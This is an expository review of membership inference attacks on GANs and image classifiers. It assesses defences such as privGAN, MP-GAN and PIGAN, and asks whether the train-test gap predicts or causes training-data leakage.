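min over all G_i, max over all D_i and D_p:  Σ V(G_i, D_i) + λ Σ E[log D_p^i(G_i(z))]

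where V is the ordinary GAN objective on partition i, and D_p^i(x) is the probability that the privacy discriminator gives to generator i having made x. The developer chooses λ, the weight on privacy.

Mukherjee and colleagues work out what this does to the generators if all the discriminators are the best possible. The generators then minimise

Σ JSD(p_i, p_gi) + (Nλ/2) · JSD(p_g1, …, p_gN)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much distributions differ. The first term pulls each generator's output towards its own partition, and the second pulls the generators' outputs towards one another. A generator that memorised its partition would do well on the first term but badly on the second, because its output would be recognisably different from the others'. With unlimited data, the partitions would all have the same distribution, and privGAN would have the same solution as an ordinary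 GAN.

The penalty acts on the generators. It reaches the discriminators only indirectly, through the images they have to judge.

Mukherjee and colleagues adapted the LOGAN attack to privGAN's multiple discriminators by giving each record the highest score it gets from any of them. They also computed the total variation distance between each discriminator's training and held-out scores, and reported the largest. The next table shows both measures for two partitions. Members made up a tenth of each dataset, so guessing would be 10% accurate. Against ordinary GANs, the attack was 47% to 72% accurate, and the distances were between 0.44 and 0.91.

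| Dataset | Accuracy, λ = 0.1 | Distance, λ = 0.1 | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Distance, λ = 1 | Accuracy, λ = 10 | Distance, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.4% | 0.31 | 12.0% | 0.24 | 9.6% | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.2% | 0.32 | 19.2% | 0.28 | 9.5% | 0.16 |
| Faces | 14.8% | 0.24 | 10.7% | 0.10 | 8.6% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 0.37 | 42.4% | 0.37 | 15.4% | 0.24 |

Attack accuracy falls close to guessing on every dataset, but the distances fall much less. On faces, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered the attack's accuracy from 10.7% to 8.6%, slightly worse than guessing, while the distance rose from 0.10 to 0.26. A better attack on the same scores could therefore have had an advantage of about 0.26, allowing for some error in the histograms. Part of the apparent protection comes from the LOGAN attack's poor performance against privGAN. It got at least 70% of the possible advantage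 against ordinary GANs, but only about 0.02 out of a possible 0.24 against privGAN on MNIST with λ = 1.

However, image quality declined as λ rose, and some classes became too common in the synthetic data. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the data's usefulness by training image classifiers on it. With λ at 0.1 or 1, the loss in accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost negligible compared with classifiers trained on data from an ordinary GAN.

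### A distance that shrinks by arithmetic

The total variation distance is an upper limit on attacks that use discriminator scores against an ordinary GAN. Mukherjee and colleagues also describe the version for privGAN as an upper limit, but it isn't one. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.1, the attack's 56.8% accuracy converts to an advantage of 0.52, above the supposed limit of 0.37.

The limit fails for two reasons. It treats each discriminator separately, whereas the attack combines them. It also compares held-out records with the *whole* training set, although each discriminator trained on only one partition. To discriminator 1, the records in the other partitions are as new as the held-out ones, and it should score them in much the same way. Let P be the distribution of its scores on its own partition and Q the distribution on records it hasn't seen. The measured distance is then

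TV(P/N + (1 − 1/N)·Q, Q) = TV(P, Q) / N

A discriminator that leaked exactly as much as before would have half the measured distance with two partitions and an eighth of it with eight partitions.

We can undo the dilution by multiplying each distance by N. The appendix to Mukherjee and colleagues' paper gives the distances for two to eight partitions with λ = 1, and the corrected values are in brackets below.

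| Dataset | Ordinary GAN | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 6 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.44 | 0.24 (0.47) | 0.08 (0.34) | 0.05 (0.32) | 0.03 (0.24) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.67 | 0.28 (0.56) | 0.24 (0.94) | 0.17 (1.00) | 0.10 (0.81) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.37 (0.73) | 0.25 (0.99) | 0.14 (0.83) | 0.06 (0.45) |

The published distances fall steadily as N rises, but the corrected ones don't. On Fashion-MNIST with four or six partitions, the leakiest discriminator seems to separate its own training records from new ones almost perfectly, and better than an ordinary GAN's discriminator does. These estimates are rough, because multiplying by N also multiplies any error in the histograms, and the correction assumes that each discriminator scores records from the other partitions as it would new ones. But they are a good reason not to take the published fall as evidence that the discriminators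 stopped memorising.

Whether the dilution protects anyone depends on what the developer releases. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest releasing one pair, or a random selection of pairs, instead of all of them. If only one discriminator is released, an attacker can't use it to find members in the other partitions, but the people whose records are in its own partition are no better protected. Mukherjee and colleagues also strongly advise against releasing the privacy discriminator, because an attacker could use it to infer membership.

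### Attacks on the generator

Attacks on synthetic images are a fairer test of the idea, since privGAN's penalty acts on its generators. Mukherjee and colleagues used a Monte Carlo attack, in which the attacker has two sets of records and knows that one contains only members and the other only non-members, but not which is which. The attacker takes 100,000 synthetic images, counts how many lie close to each set, and picks the set with more close neighbours. Guessing would be right half the time. The attack's accuracy fell from 79% against ordinary GANs to 56% against privGAN with λ = 10 on MNIST, from 75% to 64% on Fashion-MNIST, from 77% to 55% on faces, and from 62% to 52% on CIFAR-10.

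The penalty therefore seems to work as intended, at least against an attacker who has to judge whole sets of records. Adding partitions was less reliable. With λ = 1 on MNIST, the attack's accuracy was 68% with two partitions, 53% with four, 60% with six and 57% with eight.

*MGMD-GAN* (Arefin, 2024) found a clearer case of extra partitions making things worse. MGMD-GAN has several generators and discriminators, one pair per partition, and no built-in adversary. Each discriminator is meant to recognise both whether a record is real and whether it belongs to its partition. However, no term in the published loss functions links one pair to another, so they describe several separate GANs, each with less data. It is hard to see from the equations why this should reduce overfitting.

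Arefin trained MGMD-GAN and PAR-GAN on MNIST for 1,500 epochs and attacked both. Members and non-members were equally common, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Model | Discriminator attack, original objective | Discriminator attack, Wasserstein | Generator attack, original objective | Generator attack, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-GAN, 2 partitions | 84.4% | 57.2% | 80% | 66% |
| PAR-GAN, 5 partitions | 71.8% | 55.9% | 66% | 72% |
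| MGMD-GAN, 2 partitions | 72.5% | 56.5% | 65% | 69% |
| MGMD-GAN, 5 partitions | 67.3% | 56.1% | 69.2% | 70.8% |

Going from two partitions to five made the discriminator attack less accurate in all four comparisons, but it made the generator attack more accurate in all except PAR-GAN with the original objective. Switching to the Wasserstein objective weakened the discriminator attack much more than adding partitions did, but it strengthened the generator attack in three cases out of four. The gap in discriminator scores therefore seems to be a poor guide to leakage through synthetic images, which are often all that an outsider sees.

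Arefin shows the gap only as histograms. With the original objective, PAR-GAN's discriminators gave most training records scores near 1 and most held-out records scores near 0. These scores hardly changed between two and five partitions, although the attack's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 71.8%. MGMD-GAN had a much smaller gap, with scores mostly near 0.5 for both groups, but with two partitions the attack was still right 72.5% of the time, an advantage of 0.45.

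These results come from one dataset, and the tables don't show the spread between runs, so differences of two or three percentage points may be noise. Arefin also doesn't explain how the attack combined the scores of several discriminators, which makes the drop for PAR-GAN hard to interpret.

### Does each discriminator overfit more?

Splitting the data gives each discriminator less to train on. Ha, Hwang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Membership Privacy-preserving GAN* that a discriminator with access to only 1/N of the training set overfits more easily. A generator that generalises well does restrain the discriminators, but Ha and colleagues think this indirect effect is marginal. Shateri and colleagues likewise consider PrivGAN and PAR-GAN unsuitable for small training sets.

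Attacks on GANs with training sets of different sizes support the premise. *GAN-Leaks* (2019) tested the LOGAN discriminator attack on medGAN, a GAN for medical records. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.73 with 8,192 training records, 0.80 with 4,096, 0.90 with 2,048 and 1.00 with 64. If the same held for a partitioned GAN, dividing 8,192 records among four discriminators would raise the attack's score on each from 0.73 to about 0.90, unless the design also gave some protection. The same division would make less difference for a GAN trained on Instagram data, because the attack already scored 0.96 with 8,192 records.

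Ha and colleagues' alternative, MP-GAN, has one generator and one discriminator. The developer sets aside about a tenth of the data as a reference set and trains the GAN on the rest. A third network, the membership network, learns to distinguish training records from reference records. Its input is the activations inside the discriminator, taken from the third hidden layer in their experiments, rather than the discriminator's final score. The generator and discriminator learn both to produce good synthetic images and to make the membership network fail. Reference records update only the membership network's parameters.

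This goes further than closing the gap, because if two groups had the same average activations but different spreads, the membership network could still learn to separate them, and the discriminator would still have a difference to correct. In theory, once training reaches equilibrium, the activations for training, reference and synthetic records have the same distribution. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed for data the developer never had. The reference set of 20 records in their experiments is also a very small sample of non-members.

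They illustrate the effect by adding a white 3 × 3-pixel square to every MNIST training image but not to the reference images. The square hardly ever appeared in MP-GAN's output. The model had learned to leave out a feature that would have distinguished its training data from other digits.

For their main comparison, Ha and colleagues trained several GANs on just 220 records, of which MP-GAN used 200 for training and 20 for reference. After 200 epochs on MNIST, the attack on discriminator scores was more than 70% accurate against an ordinary GAN, privGAN, PAR-GAN and two differentially private GANs, while MP-GAN resisted it. Stopping training earlier didn't solve the problem for the other models, because when the attack on them was only about 60% accurate, a classifier trained on their synthetic digits was right less than 40% of the time.

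They deliberately chose such a small dataset as the worst case for a defence. It is especially bad for partitioning, since even two partitions leave each discriminator with 110 images. The comparison supports the objection for very small datasets, such as scans of patients with a rare disease, but we can't infer from it how the designs would compare on a dataset of 50,000 records.

One way to answer the objection without a reference set is to keep the partitions but use a single GAN. In *Generative Models with Information-Theoretic Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Hassanzadeh and Tillman (2022) train one generator and one discriminator on all the data and give both a code that identifies the partition. A classifier tries to recover the code from synthetic images, and the generator learns to prevent this. They prove that this penalises differences between the generator's outputs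 for different codes, as privGAN does for its separate generators.

With two partitions and λ = 10, this model, PIGAN, reduced the LOGAN attack's accuracy by 34.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 21.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with an ordinary GAN. Classifiers trained on its Fashion-MNIST images performed 3.2% worse. For the same attack accuracy, its images were generally more useful than privGAN's. This suggests the penalty can protect members without giving each discriminator less data, though the Monte Carlo attack became only 2.5% less accurate on CIFAR-10.

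### What the experiments identify

Memorisation could explain most of these results. When a discriminator memorises its training data, the gap widens and attacks work better. Limiting memorisation should then reduce both the gap and the attacks' success, even if the gap itself has no effect on the attacks. A fall in both therefore doesn't tell us whether developers should try to shrink the gap.

None of the experiments changes only the gap. Lipschitz constraints also change the scale of the scores and how smoothly they vary between similar records. Partitioning also changes the amount of data per discriminator, the number of networks an attacker can query and how the attack must combine their scores. PrivGAN both partitions the data and adds a penalty, and the main tables have no row for λ = 0, which would have separated the two effects. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that training each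 model on only part of the data provides some privacy by itself.

A more informative experiment would train GANs with and without a defence, stop each at the same raw-score gap, and compare the best attacks on them. If the defended GAN leaked less, the defence would be working by some means other than narrowing the gap. The tumour-patch experiment comes closest to this, since spectral normalisation left the gap almost unchanged but reduced the attack to near guessing. However, the original leak was small, the learning rates differed, and the gap was measured in log scores, which a few extreme values can dominate.

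No one appears to have re-tested PAR-GAN, privGAN, MGMD-GAN or MP-GAN in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest recent work on GANs, Chow and colleagues tried the LOGAN attack on music without testing these defences, and Sebag and colleagues attacked GANs trained with differential privacy.

The method used by Sebag and colleagues would be a good way to re-test privGAN. Their attack model learns from reference models whatever pattern separates members from non-members, so it doesn't depend on members scoring higher. An attacker could give it the scores from all of privGAN's discriminators together. This would show whether partitioning removes the evidence of membership or only hides it from an attack that ranks records by their highest score.

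*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that, for classifiers, reducing the gap between training and test performance consistently made attacks less successful.

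## Does the tie hold in classifiers?

Classifiers with larger train-test gaps usually leak more about their training data, and among similar models the gap predicts leakage fairly well. But some classifiers with nearly equal gaps leak very different amounts, and it is harder to show that the gap itself causes the leakage.

The idea that a discriminator's train-test gap reveals which records it was trained on came from work on classifiers. Mukherjee and colleagues trace it to attacks on classifiers' confidence scores and to the theorem of Yeom and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues borrowed their attack from the same literature. Classifiers are also easier to test, because a researcher can train a thousand small ones and measure the same accuracy gap in each. But the results don't automatically apply to GANs. A discriminator is a classifier with two classes, real and generated, but the generated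 records keep changing during training, and Shateri and colleagues note that overfitting means something different in GANs.

### How overfitting got the blame

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced the use of reference models to attack classifiers. They used Google's machine-learning service to train models that sorted shoppers into groups. With two groups, the accuracy gap was 0.015 and the attack's precision was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. With 100 groups, the gap was 0.34 and the precision was 93.5%. Precision rose with the gap at each step, but so did the number of groups, and a model with more groups outputs more numbers for the attacker to use.

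The same paper contains an early counterexample. On the 100-group task, two models from Amazon's service had larger gaps (0.47 and 0.50) than the Google model, but the attack's median precision was lower on them (74% and 84%) than on Google's (94%). Shokri and colleagues concluded that more overfitting means more leakage only among models of the same type.

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2021) makes the stronger claim that no defence can be effective unless it closes the gap between training and test accuracy. It compares six attacks with a simple one that calls every correctly classified record a member, whose advantage equals the gap. The best attack's advantage was generally between the gap and twice the gap. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the average gap was 0.22 and the best advantage was 0.31. The gap does set a minimum for leakage,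 but a defence could still remove any leakage above that minimum.

Their own defence is designed to lower training accuracy. During training, it compares the classifier's outputs on a batch of training records with its outputs on validation records of the same class, and adds a penalty for any difference between the two distributions. The penalty updates the network only through the training records, so that the network doesn't also fit the validation records. For most datasets, they combined this with mix-up, which trains the network on blends of two records and their labels.

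| Classifier | Gap before | Gap after | Best advantage before | Best advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five networks | 0.215 | 0.098 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 0.542 | 0.127 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Hospital stays | 0.280 | 0.139 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Shopping records | 0.191 | 0.152 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Test accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. On the shopping records, where Li and colleagues used the penalty without mix-up, the gap fell by a fifth and the best advantage by more than a third. This is consistent with the penalty acting on the whole distribution and not just the average, like MP-GAN's membership network. But the defence also narrows the gap, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the protection came from the narrower gap.

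### Many ways to train one network

Most of these early studies measured an attack's average success. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, by Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, instead measured the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It used the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, which compares the target model's score for a record with the scores reference models give it. Every target model was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on 30,000 small photographs from the CIFAR collections.

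The first experiment varied data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image every time it is used. Cropping shifts the picture, mirroring flips it, cutout blanks a patch, and "CIFAR policy" applies a set of changes that an algorithm selected for these images. The gap column here is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | True-positive rate |
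|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 23.5 | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.49% | 22.7 | 9.95% |
| Cutout, mirror | 98.9% | 81.43% | 17.5 | 4.61% |
| Mirror | 98.75% | 72.59% | 26.2 | 4.52% |
| CIFAR policy | 99.4% | 80.75% | 18.7 | 2.91% |
| Crop | 95.75% | 84.26% | 11.5 | 0.73% |
| Crop, cutout | 96.81% | 85.29% | 11.5 | 0.63% |
| Crop, cutout, mirror | 95.35% | 84.16% | 11.2 | 0.54% |
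| Crop, mirror | 92.93% | 82.43% | 10.5 | 0.33% |
| All techniques | 94.94% | 89.15% | 5.8 | 0.18% |

With all the techniques together, the true-positive rate is about a hundredth of what it was without augmentation. If an attacker tests all 30,000 members and 30,000 other photographs, and mistakes 30 non-members for members in each case, the attacker correctly identifies about 5,900 members against the model without augmentation but only 54 against the model with all the techniques. The second model is also more accurate, so there is no trade-off between privacy and usefulness here.

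Ranking the ten models by gap gives nearly the same order as ranking them by attack success (the rank correlation is 0.89, where 1 means identical order). The most obvious exception is mirroring alone, which has a larger gap than no augmentation (26.2 points against 23.5) but less than a quarter of the true-positive rate. I wouldn't put much weight on this exception. Mirroring usually helps photo classifiers, as it did when combined with cutout, so the low test accuracy of 72.59% may come from an unlucky run that inflated the gap.

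The second experiment gives better exceptions. Rahmani and colleagues saved one model at six points during training and attacked each version.

| Stage | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 75.9% | 67.4% | 8.5 | 0.10% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.3% | 17.7 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 72.3% | 21.3 | 4.60% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 73.2% | 24.2 | 8.31% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 75.7% | 24.1 | 14.63% |
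| 6 (last) | 100% | 76.8% | 23.2 | 18.28% |

From stage 4 to stage 6, the gap narrows by a point while the true-positive rate more than doubles. The stage 2 model, with a gap of 17.7 points, leaks less than the cropped model, with a gap of 11.5. The model trained with cutout and mirroring has almost the same gap as the stage 2 model, but its true-positive rate is 29 times as high.

Training accuracy may help explain this. A model that is right on 86% of its training data and 68% of new data has about the same gap as one that is right on 99% and 81%. But the first model still gets one training image in seven wrong and has probably memorised few of its training images, while the second has fitted nearly all of them. A network can also keep becoming more confident about its training images after its accuracy on them reaches 100%, and the likelihood-ratio attack uses that confidence. Training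 accuracy isn't the whole explanation, however, because the stage 3 model has a lower training accuracy than the cropped one and leaks more.

Stage 2 is also less safe than it looks from its true-positive rate of 0.16%, because an attacker who calls every correctly classified image a member would still have an advantage of about 0.18. Stopping early removed nearly all the confident identifications, but it did not eliminate the average leakage.

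In their largest experiment, Rahmani and colleagues attacked more than 1,000 models with the same architecture and similar training sets. The attack's true-positive rate clearly rose with the accuracy gap, but models with the same gap could differ tenfold in how much they leaked. The gap in loss gave a smoother trend with the same tenfold spread. Test accuracy predicted leakage much less well, since models with the same test accuracy could differ a hundredfold. Among models with equal accuracy gaps, those with higher test accuracy tended to leak more. These models must also have higher training accuracy, so this fits the pattern in the two tables.

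Carlini and colleagues had earlier found that models with similar gaps could differ a hundredfold in vulnerability. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that those models had different training sets, some with more easily identified records. If so, the gap is a less reliable way to compare models trained on different people's data than the tenfold spread in Rahmani and colleagues' own results suggests.

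The measured leakage also depends on what the attacker knows. When the target used the CIFAR policy, an attacker who trained the reference models with the same policy was up to five times as successful as one who didn't. The target, and therefore its gap, was the same in both cases. When the target used all the techniques, copying them made the attack less successful, perhaps because the attacker couldn't reproduce so many random changes.

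### Changing the data, the network and the training method

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, tested a wider range of models and attacks. They started with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table gives their results for one of the strongest attacks, which uses "modified entropy", a score that combines how uncertain the classifier is with how much probability it gives to the correct label. I converted their accuracies, measured on equal numbers of members and non-members, into advantages.

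| Model and data | Accuracy gap | Advantage | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, ImageNet-100 | 0.045 | 0.26 | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.109 | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| Swin Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.136 | 0.36 | 2.4% |
| Four-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 0.162 | 0.30 | 3.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with broader classes | 0.254 | 0.49 | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, noisy training | 0.280 | 0.41 | 3.0% |
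| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.376 | 0.64 | 8.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels | 0.505 | 0.75 | 9.2% |

The average advantage follows the gap closely. In the five rows that differ mainly in the data (ImageNet-100, CIFAR-10 and the three versions of CIFAR-100 without noisy training), the attack's advantage is between 0.21 and 0.26 higher than the gap. The gap accounts for most of the differences in leakage between these models, but much of the leakage is above the floor that the gap sets.

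Wrong labels are a useful test because a network can't learn them from any general pattern and has to memorise them. Mislabelling a tenth of the training images widened the train-test gap and made the attack more successful. Mislabelling half raised the gap to 0.86 and made the attacks more accurate still.

The other rows are less regular. The Swin Transformer, which was pretrained on another image collection, has a smaller gap than the four-layer network but a higher advantage. Its training accuracy was 99%, compared with 64% for the four-layer network, so this is the same kind of reversal as in the early-stopping experiment. Other attacks gave conflicting results on which of the two models leaked more.

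Noisy training means DP-SGD, the usual method for training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each update. It cut the attack's advantage from 0.64 to 0.41 and the accuracy gap from 0.376 to 0.280, but the gap in average loss rose from 1.68 to about 1.8. The model was right more often on test images, yet its average test loss was higher, which can happen when a model makes its remaining mistakes with more confidence. A developer who tracked only the loss gap would have thought the defence was making things worse.

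The gap is a much worse predictor of confident identifications. The ImageNet-100 model has the smallest gap in the table but the third-highest true-positive rate, 16 times that of the CIFAR-10 model. Part of this may be an artefact, because Chen and colleagues chose the attack's thresholds using the true membership labels, as an auditor could. When they set the thresholds with reference models, as a real attacker would have to, the advantage on ImageNet-100 fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The likelihood-ratio attack also found fewer members on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, although having only five reference models put it at a disadvantage. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models, linking generalisation to average vulnerability and memorisation to the worst cases.

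Chen and colleagues' results also exceed the ceiling that Li and colleagues had observed, which was twice the gap. Even without the true labels, an attack called RMIA reached an advantage of 0.21 on ImageNet-100, more than four times the gap. The ceiling was a pattern among the attacks and models of 2021, and a developer shouldn't use it as a safety limit.

A weak attack can understate how much a model reveals about its training data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and measured a train-test accuracy gap of 0.185. The modified-entropy attack had an advantage of 0.16, less than the 0.185 an attacker would get by calling every correctly classified image a member. An attack that sets a separate threshold for each record reached 0.45 on the same model.

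### How the trend can reverse within an architecture

Even if the gap and leakage usually rise together, one may not cause the other. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested for a causal link in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, and first showed how the correlation can mislead. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, in several sizes, and plotted the accuracy of a reference-model attack against the accuracy gap. Across all the networks, the attack tended to be more accurate when the gap was larger, but within each kind it tended to be less accurate.

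Both trends can be real. Here is an invented example in which each architecture comes in a narrow and a wide version:

| Network | Gap | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A, narrow | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Architecture A, wide | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Architecture B, narrow | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Architecture B, wide | 0.50 | 0.81 |

I made up these figures with a simple rule. Attack accuracy starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.3 for each unit of gap, so the gap does increase leakage. Width and architecture matter as well:

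1. A wide network generalises better than a narrow one, so its gap is 0.10 smaller. This lowers attack accuracy by 0.03.
2. A wide network also has more room to memorise individual records, which raises attack accuracy by 0.06. The net effect of width is therefore a smaller gap and a more accurate attack.
3. Architecture B has a gap 0.40 larger than A's, which adds 0.12 to attack accuracy. It also leaks more for reasons unrelated to the gap, which adds another 0.10.

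Within each architecture, only width varies, and it moves the gap and the attack in opposite directions, giving a slope of −0.3. When we pool all four networks, the large difference between A and B hides the small effect of width, and the best-fitting line has a slope of +0.5. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The true effect is +0.3, so the pooled slope is too large and the slope within each architecture has the wrong sign. To recover the true effect, we would have to compare networks of the same width and architecture whose gaps differ for some other reason.

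Baluta and colleagues warn against the same mistake. They call it fallacious to conclude from their plot that a larger gap protects training data, because network size and architecture affect both the gap and attack accuracy. In a larger set of experiments, attack accuracy was 0.47 higher for networks with a gap of 0.914 than for those with a gap of 0.007. Among networks with the same number of parameters, the estimated effect fell to 0.30.

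This also explains why Baluta and colleagues found a negative trend within an architecture while Rahmani and colleagues found a positive one, since the direction of the trend depends on what makes the gaps differ. Baluta and colleagues varied the size of the network, whereas Rahmani and colleagues varied how they trained a fixed network, and most of their changes reduced memorisation and the gap together.

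### A causal test

For their main study, Baluta and colleagues collected nine explanations from earlier papers. Three blame the gap, in accuracy or loss, for the success of particular attacks. Two others point to the size of the network and the size of the training set. The remaining four concern how attacks work: that models trained on similar data behave alike, that one reference model is enough, that a model's top three predictions reveal as much as its full output, and that attacks succeed when members' and non-members' outputs form separate clusters. The researchers tested each explanation as follows:

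1. They trained networks of several architectures and widths on 1,000 or 5,000 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Some networks minimised cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and others minimised squared error.
2. They ran six attacks on the networks and recorded each attack's accuracy, along with the gaps, the network's size and other properties.
3. They wrote down what they already knew about causes. Nothing measured after training can affect the network's size, for example, because a developer chooses that beforehand.
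4. A search program looked for the diagram of causes and effects that best fitted the data within these limits, with a penalty for complicated diagrams. It repeated the search on resampled data and kept the arrows that kept appearing.
5. They used the diagram to decide which properties to hold fixed when estimating the effect of another property on an attack.

The third step is essential because data alone often can't show the direction of an effect. The last step can go wrong if researchers hold too much fixed. In the paper's example, network size had an effect of 0.36 on attack accuracy, but only 0.08 with the gap held fixed, because this leaves out the part of the effect that comes through the gap.

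Baluta and colleagues tested nine explanations under two loss functions, which gave 18 hypotheses. They confirmed nine, rejected seven and left two undecided. When networks minimised cross-entropy, a larger accuracy gap increased the accuracy of the original reference-model attack. When networks minimised squared error, the gap's estimated effect was zero, although its correlation with the attack's accuracy was 0.95. A developer could therefore have used the gap to predict the attack's success very well, even though, according to the diagram, the gap did not cause it.

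Their alternative explanation is based on bias and variance. Bias is how far a model's predictions are from the truth on average across possible training sets. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to another. If predictions for a record depend heavily on which data the model saw, the model will probably generalise worse, and training on that record will also change its predictions more noticeably. Bias and variance can therefore produce both a gap and a successful attack.

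A similar result holds for individual records in linear regression, where the calculations are exact. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) defines a record's expected gap as the expected difference between its loss when the model trains without it and its loss when the model trains on it. This gap depends mainly on how unusual the record's inputs are and how badly the true relationship predicts its value. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records in the dataset.

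I'd trust the general warning about shared causes more than any single causal estimate. For another attack, the gap's estimated effect is either 0.12 or 0.68, depending on whether one assumes that the distance between members' and non-members' outputs directly affects the attack. If the gap helps to create that distance, the lower figure leaves out part of the gap's effect. Some results are also hard to believe. For networks trained with squared error, the loss gap and the accuracy of a loss-threshold attack had a correlation of 0.98, but the estimated causal effect was −0.67. Taken literally, this means that a larger difference in loss would make it harder to tell members from non-members by their loss. I suspect the method struggles to separate quantities that are so closely correlated.

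### What a developer can change

A correlation between the train-test gap and leakage is enough to make the gap useful for prediction. A developer who trains many versions of one network on the same data can use the gap to guess which versions leak most, and will usually be right when the differences are large. The guess is less reliable when the architecture or data changes, or when the attacker uses another signal.

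*DeepLeak* (2026) gives an example with model explanations, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. After better training raised a CIFAR-100 classifier's test accuracy from 45% to 80%, attacks using six of the seven explanation methods were almost as successful as before. With SHAP, a common method, the attacks' true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate went from 11.8% to 12.0%. Only with GradCAM++ did it fall substantially, from 18.0% to 6.1%.

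A defence has to act on a cause of leakage, and the gap is hard to treat as a cause because nobody can change it directly. Baluta and colleagues acknowledge this, so they had to estimate its effect from a diagram. A developer can only change the data, the network, the training procedure or the outputs, and each of these may affect leakage in several ways. If a developer closed the accuracy gap by programming a classifier to give wrong answers on some of its training images, training and test accuracy would match, but the classifier would still be just as confident about the remaining training images, and an attacker could still identify them. Random cropping also narrows the gap, but by making each training image harder to memorise.

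## Why can single records be exposed when the gap is small?

The train-test gap is an average over all the training records, so a few badly exposed records barely change it. Suppose an attacker can identify 10 of a model's 10,000 members without mistaking any non-member for a member, but learns nothing about the other 9,990. Ten people are exposed, even though the membership advantage is only 0.001.

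A developer who looks at the accuracy gap won't notice them either. Even if the model classifies all ten correctly only because it trained on them, they add just 0.1 percentage points to the gap. With a test set of 10,000 records and an accuracy of about 95%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.2 points.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a definition that makes the link between single records and the gap exact. A record's memorisation is

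mem = P(model is right about the record | trained on it) − P(model is right about the record | trained without it)

A record's memorisation is also the advantage, on that record, of an attacker who answers "member" whenever the model classifies the record correctly. Averaged over all the records and over possible training sets, memorisation equals the expected accuracy gap. So with 10,000 members, a gap of one percentage point could mean that every record has a memorisation of 0.01, which puts nobody at much risk. It could also mean that the model has completely memorised 100 records and none of the others.

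A small gap limits how many records a model can memorise in this sense. If no record has negative memorisation, a gap of one percentage point allows at most 200 of the 10,000 records to have a value of 0.5 or more. But this limit covers only leaks through whether the model's answers are right, not through how confident it is.

### Exposed records in models that generalise well

Long and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this exposure on honestly trained models, using classifiers whose accuracy gaps were all below 0.01. To choose which records to attack, the attacker runs each candidate through several reference models and counts how many other records produce similar outputs in the last layer. The attack targets records with few such neighbours, because each probably affects a model in a way that no other record would. The attacker then compares the target model's loss on each chosen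 record with the losses of reference models that were not trained on it. If a model trained without the record would have a loss that low less than 1% of the time, the attacker calls the record a member.

Long and colleagues trained 100 target models on each dataset, and each attacked record was a member in 50 of them.

| Data | Records attacked | Members found | Non-members wrongly accused | Precision |
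|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 of 20,000 | 591 of 800 | 42 of 800 | 93.4% |
| Census records | 13 of 20,000 | 34 of 650 | 12 of 650 | 73.9% |
| Breast cancer samples | 5 of 200 | 8 of 250 | 1 of 250 | 88.9% |

The evidence from MNIST is strong, because with a stricter cut-off the attack still found 195 of the 800 members and mislabelled no non-members. The evidence from the other two datasets is much weaker. The cancer figure is based on nine records that the attack labelled as members, and the attack missed about 95% of the members in the census data. The precision figures also assume that half of the candidates are members. If only one in ten were, MNIST precision would fall from 93.4% to about 61%.

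Training for longer made the digits much easier to identify as training data without widening the gap. After 1,000 epochs, training and test accuracy were 97% and 96%, and the attack found 6% of the members it targeted. After 10,000 epochs, they were 99% and 98%, and the attack found 74%. The attack selected 28 images in the first case and 16 in the second, so the groups aren't identical. A penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, cut the number of images that met a looser selection rule from 52 to 1. The paper gives two conflicting figures, 34% and 4%, for how often the attack still identified a remaining image.

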